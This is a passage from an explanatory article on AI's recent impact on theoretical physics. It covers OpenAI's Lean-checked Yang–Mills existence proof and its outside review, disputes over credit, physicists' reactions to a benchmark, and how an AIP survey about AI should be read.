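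Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half is proving the mass gap, which means that the lightest particle in the pure theory has a mass above zero, even though gluons have no mass of their own. Physicists expect this to be true and computer simulations support it, but nobody had proved it by late November. On 1 December, Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, still described the remaining puzzle as worth a million dollars.

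OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate known for his work on the strong force, to organise an outside review. His committee of five included Arthur Jaffe, who had written the prize problem's official description with Edward Witten. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, but people still have to confirm that the theorem means what its title suggests.

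The committee reported on 25 November, in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and it accepted the result after the proof passed them.

It also complained that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier human work the construction rests on. Mathematical physicists depend on credit for jobs and grants, and readers need to know where the ideas came from, though the complaint does not affect whether the proof is correct. A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's solution of another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the earlier dispute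 raised doubts about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

OpenAI's October announcement went beyond the pure theory to quantum chromodynamics, which includes quarks, and to the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee had not assessed the rest of OpenAI's material when the company released it on 25 November. OpenAI calls such manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

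The proof shows that AI can solve a problem in mathematical physics that specialists had failed to solve for decades. It changes little for experimenters, because physicists already assumed that the theory was sound. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes the result as confirming that assumption and says that AI has yet to make a recognised major discovery in physics.

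### How theorists have reacted

Raju was so astonished, excited and afraid after seeing Astra's score that he slept badly for a couple of nights. He told Kagan-Kans that AI had roughly reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do", and he does not plan to make a second version of his test.

Other theorists had already changed how they work. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin runs AI agents around the clock. OpenAI gives him a free ChatGPT subscription with an unusual amount of access. After learning that one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test was his own, he began sending Astra one of his old papers a day, and it nearly always returns a comment. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading figures, uses AI for literature searches and for calculations that "in the past were maybe too long".

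Reactions to AI's effect on students are less cheerful. Theorists have traditionally developed their judgement by doing long calculations, many of which AI can now do. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for the time being. It also reports that submissions in high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. This increase is not strong evidence that theorists are learning more about nature.

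### The survey came before the autumn results

AIP's respondents could not have been reacting to any of the autumn results when 49% of them chose AI as an important issue.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Physicists publish the AI-proposed gluon formula |
| Spring | APS News interviews physicists at the Global Physics Summit |
| Summer | Society members answer AIP's survey |
| 31 August | AIP publishes the results |
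| 8 September | OpenAI announces its Navier–Stokes proof |
| October | Raju's team releases its test, with Astra at 49 out of 50 |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its Yang–Mills proof |
| 25 November | The committee reports that the Yang–Mills proof has passed its tests |

The 49% is therefore best read as a measurement taken just before physicists learned that AI could do much more than they had known. If AIP asked again now, the figure would probably be higher, though respondents who added AI would have to drop another issue.

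The increase would probably vary by field. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, argues that machine learning enters physics unevenly because the subfields differ in scale, infrastructure and standards of evidence. A proof about Yang–Mills theory has little bearing on how a medical physicist plans radiation treatment. Astronomers and medical physicists made up 43% of AIP's respondents.

### Ordinary research

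AI's successes are much more likely to be reported than its failures. If 100 physicists each give AI a hard problem and it solves five of them, readers will hear about those five. The published cases show what AI can do, but a research group deciding how to spend its time also needs to know how often it fails and how long people take to notice.

In November, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, described using Astra to turn an idea for defining the Standard Model on a grid of points into a detailed proof. His account, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, is a guest post on OpenAI's blog. Craig had the idea and the expertise to judge the output, both of which a new graduate student may lack.

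Smaller results are a better guide to everyday theoretical work. Another post on the blog 4 gravitons discusses a case in which about $1,000 of AI use produced a significant next step in an existing research programme. The author argues that the case shows a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can achieve field-defining breakthroughs. Experimenters gain less from such a tool because they still have to build equipment and wait for data.

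Interviews can't fill the gap either. Kagan-Kans and APS News did not interview a random sample, and nobody timed the interviewees' projects with and without AI. A physics department could run a fairer test by listing its routine tasks, randomly choosing which ones people may use AI for, and comparing the total hours and later-discovered errors for the two sets of tasks. The test would have to include students as well as professors, because Demers is concerned that less experienced people will miss AI's mistakes.
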